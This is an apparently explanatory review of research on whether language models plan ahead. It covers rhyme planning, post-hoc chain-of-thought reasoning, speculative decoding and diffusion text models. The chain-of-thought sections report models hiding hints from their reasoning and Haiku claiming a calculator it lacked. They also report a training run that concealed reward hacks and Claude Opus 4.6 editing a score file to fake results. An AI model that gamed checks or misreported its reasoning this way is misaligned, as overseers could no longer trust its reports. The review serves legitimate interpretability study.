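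Finding the rhyme at the newline is not enough to show backward planning. Ma and Rui counted only whether the line ended in the new rhyme, so their results don't show whether the model prepared for it.

### Whether the words in between lead to the rhyme

To test for preparation, Maar and colleagues took a second line the model had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed its last word and had the model complete it again without the first line. The model then had no rhyme to match. If the rhyme had affected only the choice of the last word, the rest of the line should lead to the right rhyme family no more often than to any other. In all 23 models, the right family came up more often than that.

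The same was true of steered lines, which led to the *new* rhyme family nearly as often as ordinary lines led to the original one. A model that used the rhyme sound only when choosing the last word could not have produced this result. Gemma must have used the "-ight" sound at least a few words early to write "bathed in a golden" before "light".

This seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen, who found that steered lines from Qwen-3 did not favor the new rhyme. Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen-3, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the model's context, so either that line or the continued steering could decide the last word. Maar and colleagues removed both influences, so their test could better detect a small amount of preparation.

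Their test also has a weakness, because the words in a rhyme family may share a meaning as well as a sound. "Night", "light" and "bright" all concern light or darkness. The steering vector may therefore carry some of that theme, which could lead the model to write "golden" without planning a rhyme. This explanation is less plausible for a family like "-ip", and the researchers balanced some of their training lines across many different words.

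The evidence for preparation seems to concern mainly the last few words of the line. This is consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's finding that larger Qwen-3 models prepare short phrases such as "in the night". Planning can reasonably be called "universal" in the sense that a coming rhyme affects some of the words before it in every tested model, but the term would be misleading if it suggested that every model chooses an exact word before starting the line.

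Maar and colleagues also tested whether a planned answer affects the article before it. They wrote questions for 20 pairs of nouns, such as "eye" and "heart", and steered the model from one noun toward the other at the end of the question. In all 23 models, steering toward "heart" made both "heart" and the article "a" more frequent. The smallest Qwen-3 models in Hanna and Ameisen's study never predicted "an". The two results are compatible because Maar and colleagues measured a shift in frequency, not whether the model chose correctly, and their prompts included a worked answer with "an".

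Questions about eyes and hearts are also followed by different articles, so the steering vector might carry "an" or "a" directly, in which case the noun would not have caused the article. Hanna and Ameisen checked for direct effects by freezing other features, but the experiments on articles in the 23 models had no such check.

A smaller experiment with Gemma 3 27B shows why it matters whether steering changes the planned number or only the verb before it. The questions resembled "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", and the answer began "Now there", so the verb came before the number. When the right answer was 1, steering toward 3 changed the verb in 53 percent of cases but never changed the number, so it seems to have affected the verb without creating a new plan. When the right answer was 3, steering toward 1 changed the number in 9 percent of cases. The model never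 answered "1" when the researchers wrote "is" into the prompt instead of steering, which suggests that the vector for 1 sometimes affected the number directly. The experiment used only ten questions, and the effect was much larger on some than on others.

### A rhyming sound or an exact word

Nainani and colleagues looked for a feature that represents a particular later word. When Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit," they found no feature that met all of their criteria for planning at any point in the line. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word.

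When the researchers examined how the model produced "habit", they found one group of features for sounds such as "et" and another for compulsion, as in "had to grab" or "must". They suggest that the model combined sound and theme at the end of the line. Anthropic's researchers had expected to find this mechanism in Haiku.

A feature that represents a sound would usually fail this procedure, however early it acted, because it does not represent one specific later word. Suppose a model retains the sound of "grab it" throughout the second line, the sound influences a few words, and the model selects "habit" or "rabbit" only at the end. Maar and colleagues would count this as planning for a rhyme family, while Nainani and colleagues would probably count it as improvisation. Their finding on one poem is therefore compatible with the results from the 23 models.

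Maar and colleagues had less success steering toward exact words. After a first line ending in "quite tight", they steered at the newline toward either "night" or "light". Both words fit the rhyme, so the steering had to favor one word over another within the same rhyme family. It changed the probability of a given word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may develop in larger models. Haiku is the clearest case of such planning so far, since suppressing "rabbit" made "habit" almost certain.

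Nainani and colleagues also applied their procedure to 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B had solved. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. In one problem, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which requires a sorting key containing the index 1. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the key. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

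This example is convincing because the comma has little purpose unless a key follows. The evidence from a problem about tetrahedral numbers is more doubtful. The procedure found a feature for the "2" in the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6 at the lowest layer, on the word "find" in the instructions, about 160 tokens before the model began the formula. The model can hardly have worked out a formula by that layer. Suppressing the feature may have disrupted how the model processed the instructions and so changed the program it wrote. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that some features that passed had only one relevant word among their top ten.

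They then gave the 24 classified problems to the base model, which had no instruction tuning. It solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. On the tetrahedral problem, the base model had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign's features, the model wrote the correct formula. They conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans but does not create the ability to plan.

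The rhyme experiments suggest the same. Maar and colleagues found evidence of planning in base models but generally higher scores after instruction tuning. The comparison on code is weak evidence by itself because it covers few problems, and the planning problems may have been harder.

### The planning site in small models

In April 2026, Jacopin reported in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that he had reproduced Haiku's planning site in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. *Prolepsis* is his term for when a model commits to a decision in its early layers and no later layer reverses it. His prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the final rhyme word. In one, the third line ended in "about" and the fourth read "And found a hidden passage". He suppressed features for words like "about" and injected a feature for "around". This raised the probability of "around" from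 about 5 in 100 million to 0.457 when he did it at the last token of the prompt, but had almost no effect at any other token.

The effect was confined to one position, as it was in Haiku, but this position was right next to the output, so the effect is not evidence of a plan. In July, Jacopin added a note to the paper conceding that the newline has no effect on the rhyme in these models and that he had replicated only the finding that the effect is confined to a single position. He also now calls it a hypothesis that models need more than 16 layers to commit to a rhyme, because he had based that claim on a comparison of two models.

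The April paper seemed to conflict with Maar and colleagues on another point, but their tests differed. Jacopin tried six simpler methods on Gemma 2 2B, including patching and steering with average differences, and none redirected the rhyme. He made these changes at the end of the prompt and counted a success only if the target word became the model's first choice. Maar and colleagues mostly steered at the last word of the first line and accepted any word from the right rhyme family.

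In September, Jacopin repeated the newline test under conditions closer to those of the Haiku study. The prompt stopped at the newline after the third line, so the model wrote the whole fourth line. He collected 8,640 lines from three models, with and without steering. In one set from Gemma 2 2B, 703 of 720 lines began with the injected word "around". A typical one was "Around the town, she went about", which still rhymes with the third line. The steering was strong enough to determine the first word, but it did not change the rhyme at the end of the line.

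Without steering, 21 of the 720 lines ended in a word from the same family as "around", and with steering, 38 did. This simple count is misleading because many of the 38 lines repeated the injected word or contained it earlier. Among lines without the injected word, 17 ended in a word from that family without steering, and none did with steering. Jacopin decided on this recount after seeing the data, but the original count doesn't show a clear effect on the rhyme either.

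The result could still be due to the features he used. Lindsey and colleagues had made attribution graphs for Haiku, but Jacopin could not make them with these transcoders, so he searched for features that directly promote a given word. These features may make the model say "around" immediately, while a plan to say it later might involve different features. His suppression was also weaker than it sounds, because the features he suppressed were already inactive at the one position where his interventions worked. Suppressing them only added a second push to the output.

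To avoid depending on features, Jacopin patched the newline's whole hidden state. He wrote pairs of poems whose first three lines differed only in the last word of the third, and copied the newline's state from one poem to the other at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the rhyme changed to the other poem's in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). The experiment could have detected rhyme changes at a rate of 1.4 percent.

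Even a complete transfer would probably have changed fewer than a third of the lines, because the model rhymed with its own third line in only 28 percent of unpatched lines. Still, 11 lines is less than 1 percent. The newline's hidden states differed between the paired poems, so they contained information about the third line's last word. As in most of Ma and Rui's models, this information had no detectable effect on the rhyme.

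Jacopin doesn't report patching the last word itself, so his study can't show whether Gemma 2 2B retrieves its rhyme from that word. Results from other small models make it likely that it does. When Ma and Rui patched the last word at every layer, the new rhyme appeared in 37 percent of lines from Gemma 3 1B and 59 percent from Llama 3.2 1B.

### Why this limits the Haiku result without refuting it

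Jacopin describes his finding as a boundary condition, meaning that the effective position is next to the output for models of this size and with these transcoders. Ma and Rui's results make this unsurprising, since the newline had no effect in Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 or 12 billion parameters. Anthropic has not published Haiku's size, but Jacopin estimates that it is 100 to 1,000 times larger than his models. A much larger model may well have a mechanism that a model with 2 billion parameters lacks.

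The contrast between the two experiments even supports the original interpretation of Haiku. When Jacopin injected a word at the newline, the model usually produced it immediately or not at all. When Lindsey and colleagues injected a word into Haiku, it appeared at the end of the line in 70 percent of poems, so the injected feature was not just making that word more likely as the next token.

The open-model studies limit how far the Haiku result generalizes. Models with up to 70 billion parameters write rhyming couplets without relying on the newline, so a rhyme is not evidence that a model planned it at the newline. Results from one model family may not apply to another of the same size.

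The results from Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B come closest to an independent replication. In both models, steering at the newline changes the rhyme family, and the words in between lead to the new rhyme about as well as when researchers steer at the last word. These results don't show that either model plans a specific word. Researchers could test this by looking in Gemma 3 27B for features like Haiku's "rabbit" feature, suppressing them only at the newline, and checking whether the model rewrites the middle of the line to reach a different word with the same rhyme.

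## Whether the conclusion is settled before the reasoning is written

Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The written steps may produce the conclusion, or the model may have already settled on a conclusion and write steps that lead up to it, much as the middle of a line can lead up to its rhyme. As with couplets, a reader can't tell which from the finished text.

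### Working backward from a suggested answer

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model", which reported the "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also traced the model's reasoning on three math prompts. In the first, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the attribution graph showed it working out the square root of 64. In the second, the model needed the cosine of 23423, which it can't compute directly. It claimed to use a calculator, though it had none, and the graph showed it guessing, with no sign of a calculation.

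The third prompt asked the model to multiply the same cosine by 5. This time the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the graph, it worked backwards to this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5. The cosine is about 0.755, which would have given 3.78.

The researchers tested this by suppressing the features for "4", "5" and division, and the model's answer moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the written steps changed to reach the new one. In the square root problem, however, Haiku still got 8 for the root of 64 when given a different suggestion, despite some second-guessing.

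The cosine case resembles backward planning in a couplet, since a later number shapes the text leading to it. But the user supplied that number, so this doesn't show that a model picks its own conclusion in advance. The researchers also chose the prompts with a clear guess about what they would find.

### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Haiku's written steps did not show that they came from the hint. Chen and colleagues measured in 2025 how often this happens. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. The reasoning that omitted the hint was longer than the reasoning that mentioned it.

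Young applied the same six kinds of hints to 12 models with downloadable weights and found acknowledgment rates between 39.7 and 89.9 percent. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. But when Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

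How often models mention a hint also depends on its form. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), models mentioned hints written as equations far more often than hints that simply gave the answer. One possible reason is that using an equation takes some work, which tends to appear in the text.

If a hint changes a model's answer but the written reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning omits a cause of the answer. This doesn't show that the answer was settled before the reasoning was written, because the model could have reasoned through the options and the hint could have affected its choice only at the end.

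Training can also change what a model writes without a matching change in what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for *reward hacks* to the model's written reasoning. A reward hack is a shortcut that earns a good score without properly doing the task. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

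In a comparable run where the thoughts were no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. This was a small run, not part of any production model, and at the end the model still mentioned most of its hacks. But it shows that the reasoning text can fail to match the process behind the solution, and that penalizing the text can cause this mismatch.

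### Reading the answer before the first step

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether a model's answer is already present before it writes any reasoning. They gave yes-or-no questions, each followed by "Let's think step by step:", to five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. A probe then predicted the eventual answer from the hidden state at the prompt's final colon.

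They measured the probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For Gemma 2 9B the results were:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behavior | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
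| Judging sports statements | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe was most accurate on the two tasks where written reasoning barely changed the model's score. It was least accurate on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. Probes on the other four models also had their lowest AUC on logical deduction, between 0.69 and 0.78. So the answer seems to be available early mainly when the model doesn't need the reasoning.

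To find out whether the models used this information, Cox and colleagues steered them along the probe's direction. This flipped the answer often, and more often than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction. Steering also changed the reasoning. In one case the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its new answer. In other cases the model stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

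This shows that the direction influences both the steps and the answer, but it is limited evidence that the model decided early. The researchers steered at every token after the prompt, including the answer, so they may have pushed the model toward "yes" as it wrote rather than changed a decision it had already made. A stricter test would steer only at the colon and then let the model write without steering. In a model trained specifically for reasoning, steering rarely flipped the answer in either direction.

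### Reading the answer during the reasoning

Larger reasoning models show a similar difference between easy and hard questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with 120 billion. They used MMLU, whose questions cover 57 academic subjects and mostly require recall, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

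The researchers tried to predict the model's final choice at many points in the reasoning, using three methods. They applied a probe to the hidden states up to that point. In *forced answering*, they cut off the reasoning and made the model answer at once. They also used a second language model to check whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning, long before the reader of the text could identify an answer. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the text reader improved. For DeepSeek-R1, the two slopes differed by 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. The contrast between benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA Diamond.

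Reasoning is called *performative* if the model is already confident of its answer but writes as though it were still working it out. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. A probe was more than 90 percent confident in one option before the first step, and its confidence never changed.

Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. In smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the MMLU answer became readable later in the reasoning. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance.

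The forced answers help rule out the possibility that the probe's predictions came from what the probe itself had learned. But they show only that the model could answer at that point, and its answer may still change if it keeps reasoning. This happened when DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about Python. The probe reached 90 percent confidence in an answer that was correct for Python 2. At step 38, the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option.

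Changes of direction in the text seem to reflect uncertainty in the model, since they were about twice as frequent, per step, in responses where the probe's confidence was not consistently high. It is less clear whether their timing matches shifts in the probe's output. Reconsiderations tended to follow such shifts for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, but the pattern disappeared or reversed for other combinations of model and task.

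Much of the reasoning on easy questions can be cut. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95 percent, the model kept 97 percent of its original performance on MMLU and used 68 percent fewer tokens.

### Whether the probe reads the answer or the next word

Reasoning text often mentions several candidates before settling on one, so a probe that seems to detect the final answer may detect only the candidate about to be mentioned. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, distinguished these possibilities using puzzles with several candidate answers. They looked at the token just before the reasoning first mentioned a wrong candidate, when the right one had not yet appeared. They trained one probe to predict the next candidate mentioned and another to predict the final answer.

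In Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6 percent of the time and the second 22.1 percent, close to its chance level of 18.6 percent. The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. Accuracy was 18 percent sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39 percent four tokens before and 86 percent one token before. The probe could detect an artificial answer signal that the researchers added at a tenth of its full strength, so the low earlier accuracy wasn't simply due to a weak probe.

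Han and colleagues found the opposite on MMLU. They used Qwen3-8B with a probe that could read all the reasoning so far, and the final answer was much easier to predict than the next candidate. The model, task and probe all differed from those in the first experiment, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. But the second result supports the finding that answers to easy recall questions are available early, and the first suggests the same may not be true of puzzles.

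Probes in *ChainSearch* (2026) could also predict, from early in the reasoning, whether the final answer would be correct, but this may only reflect how hard the problem is, as with the medical questions above.

### The Jacobian lens

A probe detects only what researchers train it to detect. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, lists whatever words a hidden state favors, so it can also reveal intermediate steps that nobody was looking for. Anthropic used it in the citrus and "fight" experiments described earlier.

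A Jacobian is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each number of one vector on each number of another. For a layer ℓ, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where h(ℓ, t) is the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t, and h(final, t′) is the last layer's hidden state at the same position or a later one. The average runs over positions and over a thousand prompts. To read a hidden state h, the researchers compute

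word scores = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

where norm rescales the vector and W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its last hidden state into a score for every token.

The Jacobian for a single prompt would mix a general tendency to say a word with the particular use of that word in that prompt. Averaging over many prompts keeps the general tendency. If "spider" is high on the resulting word list, the hidden state contains something that usually makes the model more likely to say "spider", now or later, though the model may not say it in this case. The lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they switch to showing the next token.

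One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" at middle layers, though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, as they had done with "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 questions with one unstated step, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new word 54 percent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The model seems to have used the intermediate word to get the answer, because swapping that word took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer. This makes it less likely that the "spider" direction partly represented the number 8 and that the swap changed the answer directly.

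Models can also compute multiple steps without writing them down. When Opus 4.5 read "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. So a model that writes only the correct answer may still have computed intermediate steps.

The lens can pick up content that the text conceals, though its words need interpretation. Anthropic describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing the score. As the model typed the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". The word might reflect the model's intention, or it might just describe what the model was writing.

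The lens also misses a lot, since it covers only concepts with single-token names. Swaps involving small numbers worked poorly, perhaps because the model represents those numbers in a form the lens doesn't match. The paper calls the lens approximate and incomplete. These experiments used Anthropic's own models, but the company has released the code and a demonstration on open models. It also released commentary that it invited from neuroscientists, philosophers and interpretability researchers.

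### When the written steps do the work

On hard problems, models often can't work out the answer without writing the steps. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* reports that models without written reasoning did little better than guessing on a parity task, which asks whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a sequence. When they counted in writing, a probe for the final answer was only about 50 percent accurate until the last digit. In a model trained on the task, the probe's accuracy then jumped from 51 to 97 percent. The prompt contained the whole sequence, so the probe could have detected the answer much earlier if the model had worked it out in advance.

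Han and colleagues' puzzles gave a similar result. Llama-3.1-8B got 17.8 percent right, which is chance, when it answered directly and 51.1 percent when it wrote out its reasoning. This gain is hard to explain if the reasoning only justifies an answer the model already has.

Writing out steps could raise accuracy just because the extra tokens give the model more computation, so a better test of whether the content of the steps matters is to alter it. Cox and colleagues took questions that their models had answered correctly and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. The answer changed in at most 20 percent of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. They then restored the reasoning but introduced a mistake that implied the opposite answer. On the anachronism task, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

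Reasoning helped least on that task, and the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly. The models didn't need the reasoning text, but they still followed it when it contradicted the answer they would otherwise have given. An answer that a probe can read at the start is therefore better described as a default that the text can override than as a final decision.

The text can have this effect even when part of it comes from another source. The experiments in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) insert made-up fragments into a model's reasoning, such as a reason to avoid mentioning Einstein. As the title indicates, the fragments influence what the model writes, but its output doesn't acknowledge this.

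A model can also rely less on its hidden states when it writes out its reasoning. In the removal test that made Sonnet 4.5's sonnets worse, its accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell to nearly zero, while its MMLU scores hardly changed. On GSM8K math problems, the removal did much less damage when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. The researchers interpret this to mean that a model that writes down its intermediate results no longer has to hold them all in its hidden states.

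## Whether text is ever produced out of order

An autoregressive model fixes each token before it computes the next one, so a plan for a later word has to be in its hidden states or in text it has already written. A system that could write the later word first would need such a plan less. Speculative decoding and multi-token prediction speed up generation by producing several tokens at a time, but still in the usual order. Fill-in-the-middle training rearranges a text, and the model then writes the rearranged version from start to finish. Diffusion language models do write some later words before earlier ones, though less often than their design allows.

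### Speculative decoding

In each forward pass, moving a large model's weights out of memory often takes longer than the calculations, so processing several tokens takes little longer than processing one. Speculative decoding takes advantage of this by having a small, fast model draft several tokens, which the large model then processes in a single pass. This is possible because the draft supplies the earlier tokens that each prediction depends on, as the true text does during training.

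The software then goes through the draft from left to right. In the method of Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, it accepts a drafted token x with probability

min(1, p(x) / q(x))

where p(x) is the large model's probability for the token and q(x) is the small model's. At the first rejection, the software discards the rest of the draft. It draws a replacement for the rejected token in proportion to max(0, p − q), the amount by which the large model favors each token more than the small one does. If it accepts the whole draft, it draws one extra token from the large model.

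Suppose the next token can only be "all" or "the". The small model gives each a probability of 0.5, while the large model gives "all" 0.3 and "the" 0.7.

- Half the time, the draft contains "all". The software accepts it with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so it outputs "all" 30 percent of the time and rejects it 20 percent of the time.
- The other half of the time, the draft contains "the". The software always accepts it, because 0.7/0.5 is more than 1.
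- After a rejection, the replacement is always "the", the only token that the large model favors more.

"The" therefore appears with probability 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 and "all" with probability 0.3, as they would if the large model generated the text alone. This holds for any pair of models, because a token appears as an accepted draft with probability min(p, q) and as a replacement with probability max(0, p − q), and these always add up to p.

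The gain in speed depends on how often the software accepts a token. In this example the rate α is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. If every token had the same rate, a draft of γ tokens would yield on average

(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

tokens per pass of the large model, or about 3.7 for a draft of five. Leviathan and colleagues show a 38-token sentence about the Japanese stock market that took only nine passes. Their method made an 11-billion-parameter model two to three times faster. Even a simple table of word pairs worked as a drafter. The software accepted about one in five of its guesses in a translation task, which was enough for a calculated speedup of 1.25 times.

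The guarantee holds only for this acceptance rule. According to *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026), many practical systems use looser rules, such as accepting any token among the large model's top few choices. These rules can change the text, but the software still accepts tokens in order. The draft also isn't evidence of planning in the large model, since a different network wrote it.

### Multi-token prediction

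Engineers can also do without the separate drafter and train the large model itself to predict further ahead. In *multi-token prediction*, extra output components, called heads, use the hidden state at one position to predict the token after next and others beyond it. In the simplest version, with K heads, the loss at position t is

loss = −[log P₁(xₜ₊₁) + log P₂(xₜ₊₂) + … + log P_K(xₜ₊K)]

where each head's prediction depends only on the text up to position t.

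The second head's prediction therefore can't depend on which token the software draws from the first. Suppose a sentence could continue equally well with "New York" or "San Diego". The first head is split between "New" and "San", and the second between "York" and "Diego". If the software drew from each head separately, half of the results would be "New Diego" or "San York". Systems avoid this by treating the predictions as a draft, which the full model then checks as in speculative decoding.

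DeepSeek described multi-token prediction for its V3 model in 2024, and Google uses it in its Gemma 4 models. According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model running on one NVIDIA H100 processor produced 303 tokens per second when it used multi-token prediction to draft tokens and 204 when it didn't.

Training with the extra heads directly rewards the network for representing later tokens, but its measured effect on planning is small. It helped with some of the easier star graphs, but it only modestly reduced the tendency to represent just the next token in the small models that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained. Better prediction of later tokens also need not produce backward planning, because a head that predicts "accountant" two tokens early doesn't ensure that the model will write "an" before it.

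### Fill-in-the-middle training

Programmers often want to add code in the middle of a file. An autoregressive model that reads the file in its normal order cannot use what comes after the gap. Fill-in-the-middle training solves this by splitting a training document into a beginning, a middle and an end, moving the middle to the last place, and adding markers that label the parts. The model then learns to predict each next token of the rearranged document.

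Suppose the finished sentence is "The accountant checked the ledger twice and found the missing money". The model receives "The accountant", then "and found the missing money", and then generates "checked the ledger twice", which the software moves into the gap. A reader watching the screen sees the middle appear last, but the model still generates its tokens in sequence, each depending only on the tokens before it in the rearranged text.

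When a model fills a gap in a text, the ending is already in its input, as the suggested answer was in Haiku's cosine problem. The words it inserts lead up to that ending, much like the middle of a rhyming line, but they don't show that the model can choose an ending.

### How a masked diffusion model fills blanks

A *masked diffusion model* learns to restore missing words anywhere in a text. Makarov, Xu and Kang (2026), in *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback*, set out the standard training. The software picks a random number t between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with a blank with probability t. The network then predicts the missing tokens from the visible ones. Its loss is

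loss = −(1/t) × (sum of log P(xᵢ | visible text) over all blanks i)

where the factor 1/t makes up for the smaller number of blanks when t is small. The network is usually a transformer, but without the mask that hides later positions, so it can use words on both sides of a blank.

If each of the eight words in the answer "The train leaves at noon from platform four" is one token, then with t at 0.5 about four of them are blanked out, leaving perhaps "The _ leaves at _ _ platform _". Because the blanks fall in different places each time, the network learns to predict words from many subsets of the others. The software can then fill the blanks in any order.

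To generate text, the software starts with only blanks after the prompt. Suppose that the prompt lists two trains, one at noon from platform four and one at six from platform two, and asks for either of them. In each pass, the network gives probabilities for all the blanks at once. Under a common rule, the software fills every blank where the most likely word has a probability of at least 0.9. If there is none, a fallback fills the single blank with the most confident prediction. The answer might develop like this:

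| Pass | Words filled | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The, train, platform | The train _ _ _ _ platform _ |
| 2 | leaves, at, from | The train leaves at _ from platform _ |
| 3 | four | The train leaves at _ from platform four |
| 4 | noon | The train leaves at noon from platform four |

In the third pass, "noon" and "four" each have a probability of about a half, so neither reaches 0.9. "Four" is slightly more probable, so the fallback fills it in. That settles which train the answer is about, and "noon" becomes almost certain in the fourth pass. A later word has determined an earlier one, and the answer took four passes instead of eight.

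Filling both blanks in the same pass would have been risky because the network calculates the probabilities for each blank separately, as the heads that produced "New Diego" did. If the software had drawn both words at random in the third pass, about half the answers would have described a train that doesn't exist, such as one at noon from platform two. The threshold reduces this risk because two nearly certain words rarely conflict.

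Longer texts usually need *block-wise generation*, in which the software completes one block before it starts the next. With blocks of four words, it would finish "The train leaves at" before filling any blank in "noon from platform four". The software can therefore fill blanks in any order only within a block, which is often 32 tokens long.

Some models use *low-confidence remasking*. In each pass, the software draws a word for every blank, keeps only the drawn word with the highest probability, and turns the others back into blanks. Despite the name, it never removes a word that it kept in an earlier pass. *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (Jeon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from a rule that first chooses the position with the most confident prediction and then draws a word only there. The two rules give the same text under greedy decoding, but not when the software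 samples at random.

Suppose eight blanks are independent and the most likely word for each has a probability of 0.5. If the software chooses the position first, it writes a less likely word half the time. Low-confidence remasking keeps the most probable of the eight draws, so it writes a less likely word only if no draw produces the most likely word for its blank. The chance of that is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4 percent, so the rule removes most of the variety that random sampling should provide.

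### From LLaDA to Mercury 3

Diffusion models first became serious competitors in 2025. *Text Generation by Diffusion* reports that LLaDA, an open model with 8 billion parameters, performed comparably to Meta's Llama 2 7B but fell short of Llama 3 8B. It also reports that two versions of Inception's Mercury Coder generated 737 and 1,109 tokens per second on one H100, compared with 207 for the autoregressive Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B. The slower version beat GPT-4o Mini and three other small models on at least four of six coding benchmarks. In May 2025, Willison (2025) tried Google's Gemini Diffusion and saw it write a web page at 857 tokens per second. Google compared its quality to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheapest models.

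*DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) announced Google's open diffusion model on June 10, 2026, and reported speeds up to four times those of autoregressive generation. Google DeepMind made the model by further training a Gemma 4 model. It writes in blocks of 256 tokens and starts each block with random tokens instead of blanks. In each pass, the network reads the whole block and predicts a token for every position. The software ranks the positions by *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one token is certain. It keeps newly sampled tokens at the most certain positions until their combined entropy reaches a small limit, and puts new random tokens everywhere else.

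Until a block is finished, DiffusionGemma can replace any word it accepted earlier. The software stops revising the block when the predictions have high confidence and no longer change, which takes about 12 passes on average. It then freezes the block and moves on to the next. The model therefore still produces a long response from beginning to end, 256 tokens at a time.

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* compares the model with the original Gemma 4 and with Inception's Mercury 2. DiffusionGemma can also write from left to right with the same weights. All the scores below are with written reasoning switched on:

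| Benchmark | DiffusionGemma, diffusion | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 26B | Mercury 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition math) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 91.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 75.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 79.4 |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 | 600 |

The same network scored higher on all three benchmarks when it wrote from left to right. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the left-to-right mode also produces one token per pass instead of about 20, and most of the network's training was autoregressive. The report attributes the lower diffusion scores partly to the short diffusion training and to choices that favored speed. Diffusion models can still score well, since Mercury 2 beat Gemma 4 on two of the three benchmarks, though Inception has not published Mercury 2's size.

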